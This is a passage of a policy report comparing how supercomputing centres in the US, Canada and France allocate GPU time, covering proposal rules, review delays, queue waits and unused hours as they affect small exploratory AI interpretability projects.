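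ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* gives larger jobs higher priority and lets shorter ones gain priority faster, much as on Mira. Most weeks, Argonne also holds a "Big Run Day", when it promotes large jobs submitted by Sunday evening. Short jobs may run on idle nodes while the machine clears for a very large run, but that run can then occupy most of the machine for up to 24 hours.

The queues listed for Frontier and Aurora don't include a preemptable queue, whose jobs the scheduler can stop to make room for urgent work. Argonne offers one on Crux, a much smaller machine. According to ALCF's *Running Jobs on Crux*, preemptable jobs can use up to ten nodes for up to 72 hours, but the scheduler may kill them whenever someone submits to the "demand" queue, which is for runs of up to an hour and requires Argonne's permission. This gives approved users near-immediate access to Crux, but Argonne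 has not extended the arrangement to Aurora.

### Canada: a competition for priority

Canada also holds an annual contest, the Resource Allocation Competition, but researchers can use the national clusters without entering it. Any researcher with an active account, along with the students and staff they sponsor, can run jobs on idle capacity. Competition winners get higher priority.

More than 100 volunteer academics score new applications to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada on the project's quality and feasibility, whether the requested resources are appropriate, and how efficiently the applicant is likely to use them. Technical staff check the software and the size of the request. The Alliance then scales GPU awards according to the score, the technical justification, past GPU use, the research area and the size of the group. It judges the specific project rather than the applicant's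 wider research programme, so it too differs from what the NSF workshop wanted.

In 2025, the Alliance received 702 applications to the competition and awarded 31% of the GPU time requested, up from 21% in 2024. Capacity had tripled in a year, but requests had nearly doubled, so oversubscription, the ratio of time requested to time available, fell only from 3.9 to about 2.3. The Alliance held back 30% of GPU capacity from the competition's awards, which left room for people without an award.

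The Alliance reports that applicants generally struggle to estimate their GPU needs, and that most ask for more than they use. This supports the NSF workshop's view that AI researchers cannot easily predict their computing needs, although the Alliance's observation covers all GPU users. The large requests may also have a simpler cause, since applicants who expect to receive a third of what they ask for have an incentive to ask for three times what they need. The Alliance advises people to start using the GPUs before they apply, which they can do through default access.

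Small projects have to rely on default access, because the competition sets a minimum request of 25 "reference GPU units" for a year. These units weight each GPU model by its performance. The 2,160 GPU-hours in the earlier example would keep one GPU busy for a quarter of a year, far below the minimum. Default access requires no proposal, has no deadline and doesn't expire at the end of the year. Many groups without awards use at least as much computing as the competition's minimum.

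They get no guarantee, though. The Alliance advises such groups to request short runs, tolerate longer waits and keep jobs in the queue regularly. Short runs suit interpretability research, but it is hard to keep jobs queued when each one tends to depend on the last result.

### The case for annual review

Annual review best suits projects too large for any ordinary machine. INCITE gave Rommie Amaro of the University of California, San Diego, 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier for 2026 to study a protein on the surface of HIV. That equals 140 years on one node, or more than five days on the entire machine. Such a project needs both a large award and priority in the queue. Michael Papka, who directs the Argonne facility, says INCITE makes possible work that could not happen anywhere else.

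By comparison, an experiment on eight GPUs can run on many machines, so delaying it on Frontier harms science less, as long as the researcher can use another machine. The surveys of academic researchers found that many cannot.

Review also gives the public some account of how a centre spends its money. At the Alliance's rates, the GPU time it awarded in 2025 was worth about C$16 million. A common deadline lets reviewers compare all the large requests before awarding time. If a centre instead made large awards in order of arrival, it might have no time left when a better proposal came in. Knowing the year's awards in advance also helps staff prepare, and INCITE assigns scientific and technical support to each project.

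Annual awards can still lead to uneven use. On Mira, users hoarded their time and then rushed to use it before it expired, which made everyone wait longer. Argonne responded by letting projects that had used up their awards run extra capability jobs at normal priority during the third quarter, up to twice the original award. Projects can now run these extra jobs during the first 11 months of the year, up to 125% of the award. The policy does not cover small jobs.

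Review is harder to justify for smaller requests, because checking a plan can cost more than the computing is worth. In Canada, the Alliance raised its minimum request in 2024, mainly to reduce the number of applications, and sent smaller projects to default access. Frontier and Aurora have discretionary awards for small projects but, unlike Canada's default access, don't let researchers use idle nodes without an award.

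### Changes for AI projects in 2025 and 2026

Argonne made the clearest change with APEX, a programme for new uses of AI in science. According to insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026), applications closed on 27 February 2026, Argonne notified applicants on 27 March, and projects started on 1 May. The 63 days from deadline to start were less than a third of INCITE's delay. Projects last two years, with a review after the first, and Argonne staff work with the teams.

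ALCF's *APEX Proposal Requirements and Submissions Instructions* limits proposals to five pages, a third of the length of the INCITE narrative. The program offers machines including Tara, whose nodes each have four Nvidia H200 GPUs, and access to language models that Argonne runs as a service. APEX suits exploratory work much better than INCITE does, and it invites "unconventional" methods. But it has a fixed deadline, and it supports AI as a tool for other sciences, so applicants who want to study how language models work would have to present the study as a contribution to some scientific field.

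For 2026–27, ALCC dropped the preliminary proposal for all applicants, including AI researchers, which removes a stage of paperwork. It also began accepting requests for allocations of up to three years, with a renewal application each year. The main proposal is still due on one day a year.

The department's larger AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which funds teams to speed up scientific research with AI. As of October 2026, it had selected 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). It is also adding two machines, Lux and Discovery, which Oak Ridge is working on with the chipmaker AMD. Oak Ridge aimed to have Lux running by July 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*.

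The mission's smaller grants have much shorter timelines than the department's main computing competitions. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* describes Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work. A team that began such a project on the day of the INCITE deadline and depended on INCITE for its computing would wait more than six of those nine months for access.

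## France: continuous access to the Jean Zay supercomputer since 2019

French researchers can apply for time on Jean Zay, the country's main public supercomputer for AI, on any day of the year, and most AI projects get it without committee review. The project began when Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, proposed a supercomputer designed specifically for AI in a report on AI policy published on 28 March 2018. The research ministry gave the task to GENCI, the national agency that buys supercomputers for researchers and awards time on them.

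GENCI built a shared machine instead. According to GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l’Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*, talks with AI researchers showed that the same hardware could serve both them and researchers running simulations. IDRIS, a national computing centre at Orsay, near Paris, was already due for an upgrade, so GENCI added the AI researchers' requirements to the tender for the upgrade. Jean Zay opened in 2019 and has grown several times since. GENCI's *Annual Report* for 2025 lists 1,832 V100, 416 A100 and 1,456 H100 GPUs, which are three successive generations of Nvidia chips.

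AI researchers and simulation researchers used the same hardware, but at first under different allocation rules. GENCI created a route called dynamic access for people developing AI algorithms, with awards of up to 50,000 GPU-hours for a year. Other researchers could get less than 1,000 GPU-hours for six months without waiting for one of the two annual calls, according to an old user guide from IPSL, a French climate research institute.

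On 10 January 2022, GENCI extended dynamic access to every field and to all three national computing centres. GENCI's *New allocation campaign* (2022) attributes the change to the route's success among AI researchers. *Le calcul au service de la connaissance*, Lechantre's 2025 presentation for GENCI, counts 1,384 new dynamic projects in 2024, 334 of them outside AI. Quantum chemistry had about a hundred active dynamic projects in 2025, while the field's committee received just over 50 applications for larger awards.

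### Dynamic and regular access

Researchers who need more than the dynamic ceiling apply for regular access, in a process that resembles the annual competitions in North America but runs twice a year. The terms below come from GENCI's access rules of May 2023 and its *Le calcul au service de la connaissance* (2024).

| | Dynamic access | Regular access |
|---|---|---|
| Size of award | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours and 500,000 processor core-hours | Anything larger |
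| When researchers can apply | All year | All year, but review takes place twice a year |
| Who decides | The director of the computing centre | Expert committees, then GENCI |
| Duration | One year, renewable | One year, renewable |
| Who can lead a project | Permanent staff, postdocs and engineers; in AI, also doctoral students and Master's interns | Permanent staff, postdocs and engineers |

GENCI counts GPU time in V100-hours, and an hour on the faster A100 counts as two. According to IP Paris' *GENCI national clusters*, requests at the three centres count towards a single ceiling. The 2,160 GPU-hours in the earlier example would count as 4,320 V100-hours on A100s, less than 9% of the maximum. Even holding the GPUs all day would use only 9,600.

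The centre's director still judges the scientific and technical quality of dynamic requests and can ask a specialist for an opinion. But according to jean-zay-doc's *Jean-Zay administrative procedures*, a guide that users wrote for each other, three to five lines about the project were enough for a request of up to 10,000 GPU-hours. That is too short for a table of planned experiments, so a researcher who doesn't yet know what the second experiment will be is at no disadvantage.

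The small sums involved make it easier to defend letting a director approve requests without a committee. At the end of 2022, GENCI put the full cost of a V100-hour at €0.36. At that rate, a director can approve up to about €18,000 of GPU time, and the average dynamic request, for 10,000 GPU-hours, costs €3,600.

Letting students lead projects also matters for AI, where doctoral students run many of the experiments. On Horizon, a student must join a project led by a principal investigator. In France, a doctoral student can hold an award personally if the head of the laboratory signs the request. The 2023 rules allowed this only in AI, but GENCI's report for 2025 mentions no such restriction. Each person can hold at most two dynamic awards, which must be for different subjects.

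Regular access is slower. In 2022, applications for the spring round closed on 14 February and awards began in early May, about eleven weeks later. A team that missed the deadline had to wait for the next round, which began in November. GENCI offers "transition" access to reduce the delay. Applicants for a regular award can request a dynamic award on the same form and start work while experts review the larger proposal. If the experts reject it, the dynamic award still runs for a full year. Teams that need roughly 500,000 GPU-hours or more, too much for a regular award, can turn to the European Union's shared supercomputers.

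Projects with regular awards can also request more computing time after six months, halfway through the award. GENCI sets aside a quarter of each round's computing time for these requests, which experts review like new applications. The extra time can be as large as the original award. Holders of either type of award who have used up their hours can ask for a top-up at any time, but only enough to finish a calculation or two.

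### A few days or three weeks

GENCI advertises dynamic access as taking a few clicks and a few days, but users have reported longer delays. The jean-zay-doc guide estimates that the whole procedure takes about three weeks, plus one to two months for people who need a security check. IPSL's guide gives about three weeks for French nationals and up to several months for others. Neither guide is dated, but both describe dynamic access as open only to AI researchers, so they describe the system as it was before 2022. The jean-zay-doc guide also uses a 2021 award as its example.

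GENCI's promise covers the award but not the opening of the account, so the two versions conflict less than they seem to. Lechantre's October 2025 presentation gives a few days for the director's decision, a few more if an expert has to review the request, and then "a few days or weeks" to validate and open the account. By both official and user estimates, then, opening the account can take longer than getting the award.

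The users' guide shows where the time goes:

| Step | Time, according to users |
|---|---|
| Register on the application website | 5 minutes |
| Describe the project and get the laboratory head's signature | 15 minutes, then 1–2 days |
| Request a computing account and get two signatures | 15 minutes, then 1–2 days |
| Security check, for some applicants | 1–2 months |
| Receive a login from IDRIS | About a week |
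| Wait for IDRIS to authorise the user's network address | 2–3 days |

The researcher spends barely half an hour on the forms and the rest of the time waiting for other people. IPSL advises applicants to tell their laboratory's director and security manager in advance, since a request stalls until both have signed. Applicants must also supply a fixed network address at their institution, so they cannot log in directly from home.

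Three weeks is about a sixth of the length of the median project that Hao and colleagues surveyed. With a two-month check as well, the delay is about two thirds of that length and would use up much of a Master's internship. Under the 2023 rules, the computing centre decides whom to admit even after it has approved the project, and it can consult the research ministry's security officials. Researchers who already have an account don't need to request another to start a new project, so the delay falls mainly on newcomers, and most heavily on foreign ones.

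These are two laboratories' impressions from around five years ago, and nobody seems to have published measurements since. Even so, the worst-case wait in the users' guide is under three months, less than half the 200 days between INCITE's deadline and the start of its awards, and French researchers can apply at any time.

### Queue priority and unused hours

Jean Zay uses the Slurm scheduler, and researchers can run interactive jobs or work in notebooks, which execute code a piece at a time. GENCI applies fair share, as Canada does, but halves the weight of past use every 14 days instead of every seven. A burst of experiments before a conference deadline therefore lowers a project's priority for longer. But GENCI calculates fair share for each project, not for the whole research group as in Canada, so a doctoral student with a separate award does not lose priority when labmates run jobs.

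The scheduler compares a project's use with the size of its award, which covers a full year, so a short project can lose priority without exceeding its budget. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example requests exactly the hours needed and uses them over 60 working days, or twelve weeks. That is more than four times the rate that would spread the award evenly over the year, so the project's priority would fall. Requesting four times as many hours would avoid this, which gives people with short, intensive projects a reason to ask for more than they expect to use.

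A project can keep running jobs at low priority until it has used 125% of its award, and then GENCI blocks it. Low priority delays jobs little when few others are queued, but Jean Zay is probably busy most of the time.

Unused hours expire at the end of the year, though GENCI asks project leaders to give back what they won't need. In its example, a project with 12 million hours has used only 4 million after six months. If it expects to continue at the same rate, it will need another 4 million and should return 2 million of the 6 million meant for the second half. The centre's director can then give those hours to other projects, including new dynamic ones. Other users can't use the 2 million left over from the first half, because GENCI had already set that capacity aside.

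This system relies on users to volunteer their unused hours, whereas the US Department of Energy cuts awards on fixed dates. A French team that starts slowly keeps its hours for later. At renewal, GENCI marks down projects that neither returned unused hours in time nor explained why they hadn't used them. It accepts staff shortages, software bugs and poor estimates as explanations. A failed experiment that changed the plan would presumably count too, though GENCI doesn't list it.

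GENCI has begun to offer strategic allocations for very large projects, which give a team hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to use within two or three months. It tested these on six projects that had applied for regular access. One came from pyannoteAI, a start-up whose software works out who is speaking in a recording. The company acknowledges a dynamic, a regular and a strategic award for its work on Jean Zay, and credits its results to being able to iterate quickly at scale.

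Small projects have no such route, but one interpretability team got something similar. The ALMAnaCH group at Inria, the national computer science institute, was among the first users of Dalia, a separate IDRIS system with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. In a three-month project due to end in early 2026, the group planned to train sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features, on French language models of up to 24 billion parameters. The models contain planted trigger phrases that make them switch language, so the researchers already know one mechanism to look for.

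### Demand in 2025

In 2025, 1,693 AI projects used Jean Zay or Adastra, the national supercomputer in Montpellier. GENCI's committee for AI was responsible for 1,198 of them, and the other 495 applied AI in fields such as biology and physics. Most of the AI committee's projects were small and got their computing time through dynamic access.

GENCI puts demand for Jean Zay at five times supply, and *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, puts it at more than five times. But in GENCI's annual report, IDRIS's director, writing about the new H100 GPUs, says two to three times, and the head of the evaluation committee says the vast majority of requests were met. GENCI received requests for 171 million GPU-hours in 2025 across all its machines. It awarded nearly 100 million to AI projects, which it describes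 as 80% of the total, so it must have awarded about 125 million in all. If requests and awards are counted in the same units, researchers asked for only about 1.4 times what they got, so the fivefold figure must measure something else, perhaps demand for particular GPUs, and isn't comparable with the Canadian ratio of 2.3.

Academic researchers may face more competition for the newest hardware than these totals suggest. Companies can use GENCI's machines for free if they publish their results. According to GENCI, they account for 21% of all GPU-hours but 70% of those on the H100s. The 70% figure is doubtful, because GENCI equates it with about 630,000 hours a year yet credits a single company, LightOn, with 800,000 H100-hours in 2025.

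### Why half the awarded hours went unused

The AI committee awarded 74 million GPU-hours, in V100 units, to projects that began in 2025. Its projects used 36 million, or 49%. This looks like waste on a machine with long waiting lists, and GENCI does not explain the gap.

Much of the gap may be an effect of the calendar. Awards last a year, but few of them start in January:

| Start of award | Share used by 31 December at a steady rate |
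|---|---|
| 1 May (regular access) | 67% |
| 1 November (regular access) | 17% |
| Spread evenly over the year (dynamic access) | 50% on average |

GENCI divides its regular hours equally between the two rounds, so teams using their awards at a steady rate would have used 42% of them by the end of the year, which puts 49% slightly ahead of schedule. This comparison holds only if the 36 million hours exclude work on awards from 2024. If they include it, hours used by older projects would offset much of what the new ones had not yet used, and the timing of the rounds would explain less of the unused time. GENCI's wording is compatible with both readings.

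Comparing Lechantre's figures for theoretical and plasma physics with the AI figures could be misleading, because the physics figures probably include older awards. In 2024, the physics committee's projects used 6.1 million of the 7.7 million GPU-hours it awarded, or 80%, which looks better than the AI result. But they also used 14% more processor core-hours than it awarded, which would be very hard to do if most of the awards had just begun.

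Long queues could also explain a shortfall across the whole committee, but only if GENCI had awarded more time than the machines could deliver, or if other fields' jobs had taken the capacity. Otherwise, when one project waits, another of the committee's projects is using the GPUs, so the total number of hours used stays the same. GENCI's award committee is supposed to avoid awarding too much time by checking the expected load on each machine.

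Users probably request more than they need, given the incentives described above, and the average dynamic request happens to match the 10,000 GPU-hours that users told each other would be approved easily. But small awards can't account for most of the 38 million unused hours. The AI committee reviewed just over 80 regular projects in 2025, which leaves about 1,100 dynamic ones. At 10,000 GPU-hours each, the dynamic projects would have received 11 million hours. Even if they had used none of that time, larger projects would account for at least 27 million of the unused hours.

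By the same arithmetic, changed plans in small exploratory projects could have only a limited effect. Large projects can also change course, for instance by abandoning a training run after a disappointing pilot, but GENCI doesn't publish how often teams give each reason. Only the calendar's effect can be estimated from the published figures, and it could be large enough to explain the 49% on its own. The figure is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers waste computing time.

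### What users and auditors concluded

In GENCI's 2025 survey, 99% of users said they were satisfied or very satisfied, and about 70% expected to need more GPU time. GENCI doesn't report how many people answered or what they thought of the queues. Free access may also have raised satisfaction, and the survey leaves out anyone who gave up during the security check. Widespread anger among users is unlikely given these responses, but they don't show whether users get results fast enough to plan their next experiment.

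The Cour des comptes consulted AI researchers for its April 2023 report. In a passage that GENCI quotes, it concluded that the supercomputer was a sensible measure that met a real need. It was assessing the decision to build Jean Zay, not how GENCI allocates time on it. In November 2025, the Cour des comptes counted the machine and the engineers who help researchers use it among the successes of France's AI strategy. It also found that requests had exceeded capacity after every extension between 2020 and 2022.

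## United States: ACCESS and the National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also lets researchers request small awards at any time. It funds supercomputers at universities and research centres across the country, most of which share an application system called ACCESS. Small requests through ACCESS usually get a decision within a day. Since January 2024, the NSF has also led a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers AI researchers many of the same machines, along with services from private companies. However, applications to the pilot require more detail and take much longer to get a decision.

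### From XSEDE to ACCESS

ACCESS replaced XSEDE in 2022. XSEDE usually processed small startup requests within two weeks, according to NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. A committee reviewed larger requests four times a year. Researchers who applied by the 15 January deadline could start on 1 April. Requests also far exceeded supply. In one March round, HPCwire reported, applicants asked for 917 million computing hours and received 324 million, about 35%.

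*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) uses cuts to XSEDE awards to study how computing time affects research. XSEDE's committee first recommended an amount of computing time for each project as if supply were unlimited, and a formula then reduced every recommendation to fit that quarter's supply. Equally deserving projects could therefore receive different shares of what they needed, depending on when they applied. Across 711 projects, a 10% larger award led to 15% more papers. Researchers with more computing time also worked on newer and less popular topics, including some they had never studied before.

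The effect is surprising because it is larger than the increase in computing. The study also measured how much computing time researchers received, not how long they waited for it. Still, the results suggest that researchers give up some of their more exploratory work when computing time is scarce.

ACCESS promised to match the effort of writing a proposal to the amount of computing requested. ACCESS's *Project Types* lists four tiers:

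| Tier | Maximum credits | Proposal | Review | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Abstract | Check of eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Check of eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Up to three pages | Panel judges merit | Any time |
| Maximize | Awarded in each machine's own units | Up to ten pages | Panel judges merit | Twice a year |

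Awards in the first three tiers last as long as the research grant supporting the project, or 12 months if there is no grant. A laboratory with a three-year grant can therefore use one allocation for several papers, which comes close to the broader awards that participants in the NSF workshop wanted. Graduate students can lead projects, though NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations* requires a faculty or staff co-leader for an Explore request. Since September 2025, every user has needed an affiliation with a US institution and a matching email address, which excludes independent researchers.

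### What the credits buy

*ACCESS* (Boerner, Deems and colleagues, 2023) describes credits as a universal currency. Applicants do not have to name a machine in advance. Once they have credits, they exchange them for time on one or more machines, at a rate each machine's operator sets. Since March 2025, operators have been able to change their rates in response to demand, so the same award can provide more or less time later.

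DeltaAI, an NCSA machine for AI research, has 152 servers with four H100-class GPUs each. According to Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI*, requests for less than 11,250 GPU-hours belong in the Explore or Discover tier. If that figure corresponds to the Discover limit of 1.5 million credits, each GPU-hour uses about 133 credits, so an Explore award would provide 3,000 GPU-hours and an Accelerate award 22,500.

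An abstract is therefore enough to request the 2,160 GPU-hours in the earlier example. *Latent Introspection* took 600 GPU-hours, including all the discarded designs, and would have used a fifth of an Explore award. Holding eight GPUs for ten hours a day over 60 days takes 4,800 GPU-hours, which requires a one-page Discover proposal.

ACCESS releases credits in two halves and requires a progress report before the second. The first half of an Explore award converts to 1,500 GPU-hours on DeltaAI, so at nine rounds a day the researcher in the example would have to report after about 41 working days. The University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program* describes the report as a simple project update. The researcher writes it after seeing the first results, when it is much easier to say what the remaining time is for.

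An approved project is not guaranteed time on a particular machine. Under ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, an operator can reduce or decline an exchange if the machine does not suit the work or is too busy. The researcher can then use the credits elsewhere without writing a new proposal.

### Nine days to the first job

*Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026) gives the median time for each stage between starting a request and first using a machine. Deems previously led the ACCESS allocation service.

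| Stage | Days in 2022 | Days in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the request | Not given | 0.6 |
| Decision on the project | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Researcher asks to exchange credits | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Operator approves the exchange | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| First use of the machine | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Total | 12.8 | 9.0 |

The two approvals together took less than two days in 2024. More than half of the nine days came after the second approval, when the operator still had to open an account and the researcher had to start using it. Deems says accounts are available in about three days, so a researcher with code ready to run could probably start in less than a week. Even nine days is only 7% of the median project length in Hao and colleagues' survey.

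ACCESS approved 91% of projects, and Deems puts the share approved within about one business day at 83%. The University of Michigan's guide broadly supports this, reporting that the Explore form takes 10 to 20 minutes and that many users hear back within a day. But Hart, Deems and Herriott explain in *From Vision to Evaluation* that the detailed figures come from the service's own staff, who also designed the measures. The total waiting time is a sum of medians from separate stages, so it isn't the median for a whole request, and it leaves out anyone who received credits but never ran a job. No outside body seems to have checked the waiting times.

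Large requests still take longer. Awards from the Maximize round that closed on 31 July 2026 began on 1 October, 62 days later, which is less than a third of INCITE's delay. Applicants can start on a smaller award while they wait. Maximize proposals must also include performance measurements of the code, much as under XSEDE. According to ACCESS's *Announcements*, one round in 2024 drew 91 proposals and produced 90 awards, and the average project received 90% of what it requested. The most common fields were in physics, astronomy and materials science.

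### Waiting to run on DeltaAI and Delta

Researchers with generous awards may still have to wait for a machine. ACCESS now publishes queue waits for individual machines. The figures below, from ACCESS's *DeltaAI* and *Delta GPU*, cover the 30 days to 26 October 2026. Delta is an older NCSA machine.

| Queue | Average wait | Average run | Walltime limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaAI, production | 2.6 hours | 1.1 hours | 48 hours |
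| DeltaAI, interactive | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Delta A100, production | 5.1 hours | 1.5 hours | 48 hours |
| Delta A100, interactive | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 1 hour |
| Delta A100, preemptable | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 48 hours |

The choice of queue affects the example researcher more than anything in the application. The researcher would complete fewer than three rounds a day with a 2.6-hour wait before each experiment, but nine with a six-minute wait. ACCESS gives a range of 0 to 34.9 hours for waits in DeltaAI's production queue, apparently for daily averages, so the researcher might get no result on a bad day.

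A half-hour experiment on eight GPUs fits easily within the limits of DeltaAI's interactive queue. It needs two nodes, and the queue allows four. It takes one node-hour, and each user's running jobs can total eight. Interactive jobs use more of an allocation per GPU-hour, but an Explore or Discover award is often large enough to cover this for a small project.

The obstacle is that ACCESS tells users to keep the queue for development and testing and to run production work elsewhere. NERSC draws the same distinction, which is just as hard to apply to interpretability work there. NCSA may well tolerate nine short experiments a day, since per-user limits already prevent anyone from taking over the queue, but the written advice is unclear on whether this is allowed.

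Backfill probably also explains part of the difference in waits, since interactive jobs are shorter. Both DeltaAI queues list the same 152 servers, so the figures do not show how quickly interactive jobs would start if everyone used that queue.

A half-hour experiment suits Delta's preemptable queue because it loses at most half an hour if the scheduler stops it. Yet users ran only 240 preemptable jobs on the A100s during the month, against 79,251 in the production queue. The preemptable queue's shorter wait may not be reliable. On Delta's A40 GPUs, preemptable jobs waited 6.9 hours on average, compared with 4.2 hours for production jobs.

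Researchers can avoid the queue by exchanging their credits for virtual machines on Jetstream2. But Jetstream2 staff warn that GPUs are limited and that requests to raise a project's GPU quota need strong justification.

### A request through the NAIRR pilot

The NAIRR pilot began after a White House order in October 2023 gave the NSF 90 days to launch it. Applicants need an AI project and a US base, and non-profit organisations can apply as well as universities. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the process as it stood in January 2026:

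1. The researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages, at any time.
2. At least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly cycle, with a soft deadline on the 15th.
3. A committee with a representative from every provider matches successful proposals to machines or services. It can change the amount or the machine.
4. The pilot notifies successful applicants within three months.
5. The provider sets up access, which takes one to three weeks.
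6. The researcher finishes using the resource within 12 months and reports on progress.

At worst, the researcher waits almost four months to run a first job, nearly as long as Hao and colleagues' median project. The usual wait is seven to eleven weeks, which includes set-up and the six to eight weeks Deems gives for review and processing. That is still five to nine times as long as ACCESS takes.

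Official estimates of how long a decision takes have grown since the pilot began. University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) reports that, under the May 2024 call, researchers who applied by the 15th would have a decision by the end of the month. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written after that call opened, moved the date to the end of the following month. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations* still says that reviews generally take less than a month, but that may not include matching. Unlike ACCESS, the pilot does not appear to publish measured times, so outsiders cannot tell whether decisions have slowed or the early estimates were too optimistic.

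Matching can also cause a delay that these figures don't include. DeltaAI's main processors use a different instruction set from those in most servers, so software compiled for those servers won't run on it. A team that prepared its code for such a server but received time on DeltaAI would have to rebuild it first.

### "Show your math!"

The pilot's reviewers look for a feasible method, a team with relevant experience and a project that is ready to start. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to submit "when you are ready to immediately use the requested resources". Applicants then wait two or three months. A researcher who keeps working in the meantime, perhaps on a single local GPU, may have moved on to a different question by the time the award arrives.

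Applicants also have to supply a "detailed resource calculation" based on earlier work, and the list of common mistakes includes the reminder "show your math!" The pilot's first call, in early 2024, was somewhat less strict. Applicants were asked for an estimate "to the extent possible", but still with supporting data and a breakdown into separate computations.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives examples of good and bad calculations. In the bad example, the applicant asks for 18,000 node-hours and mentions earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, but never shows how those numbers lead to the total. Michael and Middelkoop compare the reviewer to someone grading a maths problem, who needs to see every step.

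In one example application rated excellent, the applicant expects to train models 40, 40, 100 and 20 times for four tasks, or 200 times in total. Training the model once had previously taken about 500 GPU-hours, so the 50,000 GPU-hours requested would cover 100 runs. The applicant also requests time on a second machine, presumably for the other 100.

A researcher who does not know what the second experiment will be can still write a similar estimate. A reviewer can check the sum behind the earlier example's 2,160 GPU-hours without knowing what any of the experiments will test. The excellent example also gives only the number of runs and roughly what they are for. The guidance asks for an approach across "project phases, experiments, and/or tasks", so a description by phase should be enough. Deems tells applicants that AI needs are harder to calculate than those of traditional supercomputing,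 but that "less precise" does not mean "no way to know".

The number of experiments is the difficult part to justify. A hyperparameter sweep has a natural size, but the number of rounds in an interpretability project depends on how soon a hypothesis works out. A request that covered only the experiments published in *Latent Introspection* would have been far too small for the project. An experienced group can point to records from a previous project and ask for a similar margin for extra experiments. A new group has no such records, and a reviewer may mistake an unexplained margin for careless arithmetic.

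The pilot's rules do not exclude exploratory work, but they go against the NSF workshop's advice to welcome loosely defined AI proposals. They suit exploratory work better once the award has started. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, project leaders write two or three paragraphs after one month and again after six, then a three-page final report. They can use these reports to explain a change of plan, but if the change requires more computing, they have to apply for a supplement through a process similar to the original application.

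### Start-Up and Sandbox projects

The organisers of the NAIRR Pilot expected projects from the first call to finish within six months, then extended the limit to twelve months in May 2024. The extension gives teams more time for failed experiments, though ACCESS awards backed by multi-year grants still last longer.

By September 2025, the pilot had added Start-Up projects, which researchers request through an online form with an optional one-page attachment. The pilot reviews these requests within two weeks. Each project gets a small, fixed amount of time on one machine for up to three months, which is long enough for the 60 working days in the earlier example. However, the projects are mainly meant for testing code and collecting the measurements needed for a full proposal. This helps new groups that lack records, but they then have to submit a second application.

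For a small project on a publicly funded machine, an ACCESS Explore award is usually a better choice than a NAIRR pilot award. It takes about a day to approve instead of up to two weeks, it can last at least four times as long, and most ACCESS machines are also in the pilot. Columbia University recommends using both, since work on an existing allocation provides evidence for a NAIRR request. An interpretability team could use an Explore award to measure how much computing time its experiments need, and apply to NAIRR only if it needed more time or a commercial service.

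Sandbox projects opened on 20 January 2026. NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* describes them as isolated environments for experimentation and development, open to anyone interested in exploring AI resources. They sound well suited to trying out ideas, but the page doesn't specify how many GPUs a user gets or for how long. The pilot also has "Deep Partnerships", in which a company works closely with selected research teams, with separate deadlines for each partner.

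### Interpretability as a priority

The pilot has included interpretability from the start. Its first call focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the example topics included making models more interpretable and ensuring that they obey safety guarantees. In May 2024, the pilot expanded to many subjects, including AI safety, cancer treatment and farming. Since at least September 2025, it has listed six focus areas, the first of which covers AI methods that enable scientific discovery and "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". Safety is no longer named in the list, so alignment researchers may have to present their work as interpretability, security or trust. The pilot considers projects outside the six areas only as a second priority.

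This gives interpretability researchers an advantage that they lack in most national competitions, where reviewers compare them with physicists and chemists. It helps them win an award but doesn't shorten their time in the queue. A researcher with a NAIRR award for DeltaAI still needs the interactive queue to avoid waits of several hours.

A commercial cloud could remove that wait, because customers typically start a machine when they need it. In January 2026, the pilot offered cloud computing from Microsoft, Voltage Park, and IBM and its partners. Offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which the pilot had paused by September 2025, were still paused. Dahan and colleagues do not say why. By May 2026, the pilot still listed Amazon and Nvidia as partners but no longer listed Google.

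Other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, provide credits for running their own models. These credits suit studies of how a model responds to prompts, but not experiments on its activations. Researchers can run those experiments through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service built for interpretability.

### The Operations Center

On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that the NSF had chosen it to run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with TACC. The award is worth $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). It pays for the center itself, a national portal, user support, training, and coordination of the institutions and companies that supply the computing. Bruch says the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. That is roughly 360 a year, while ACCESS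 received 1,167 requests in its first year and approved more than 93% of them.

Neither Bruch nor the NSF gives new allocation rules. Bruch mentions "clear processes for requesting and using services", and the NSF says the center will move "appropriate functions" of the pilot into the permanent system but doesn't list them. Neither sets a target for how quickly researchers should get a decision or says whether Start-Up and Sandbox projects will continue.

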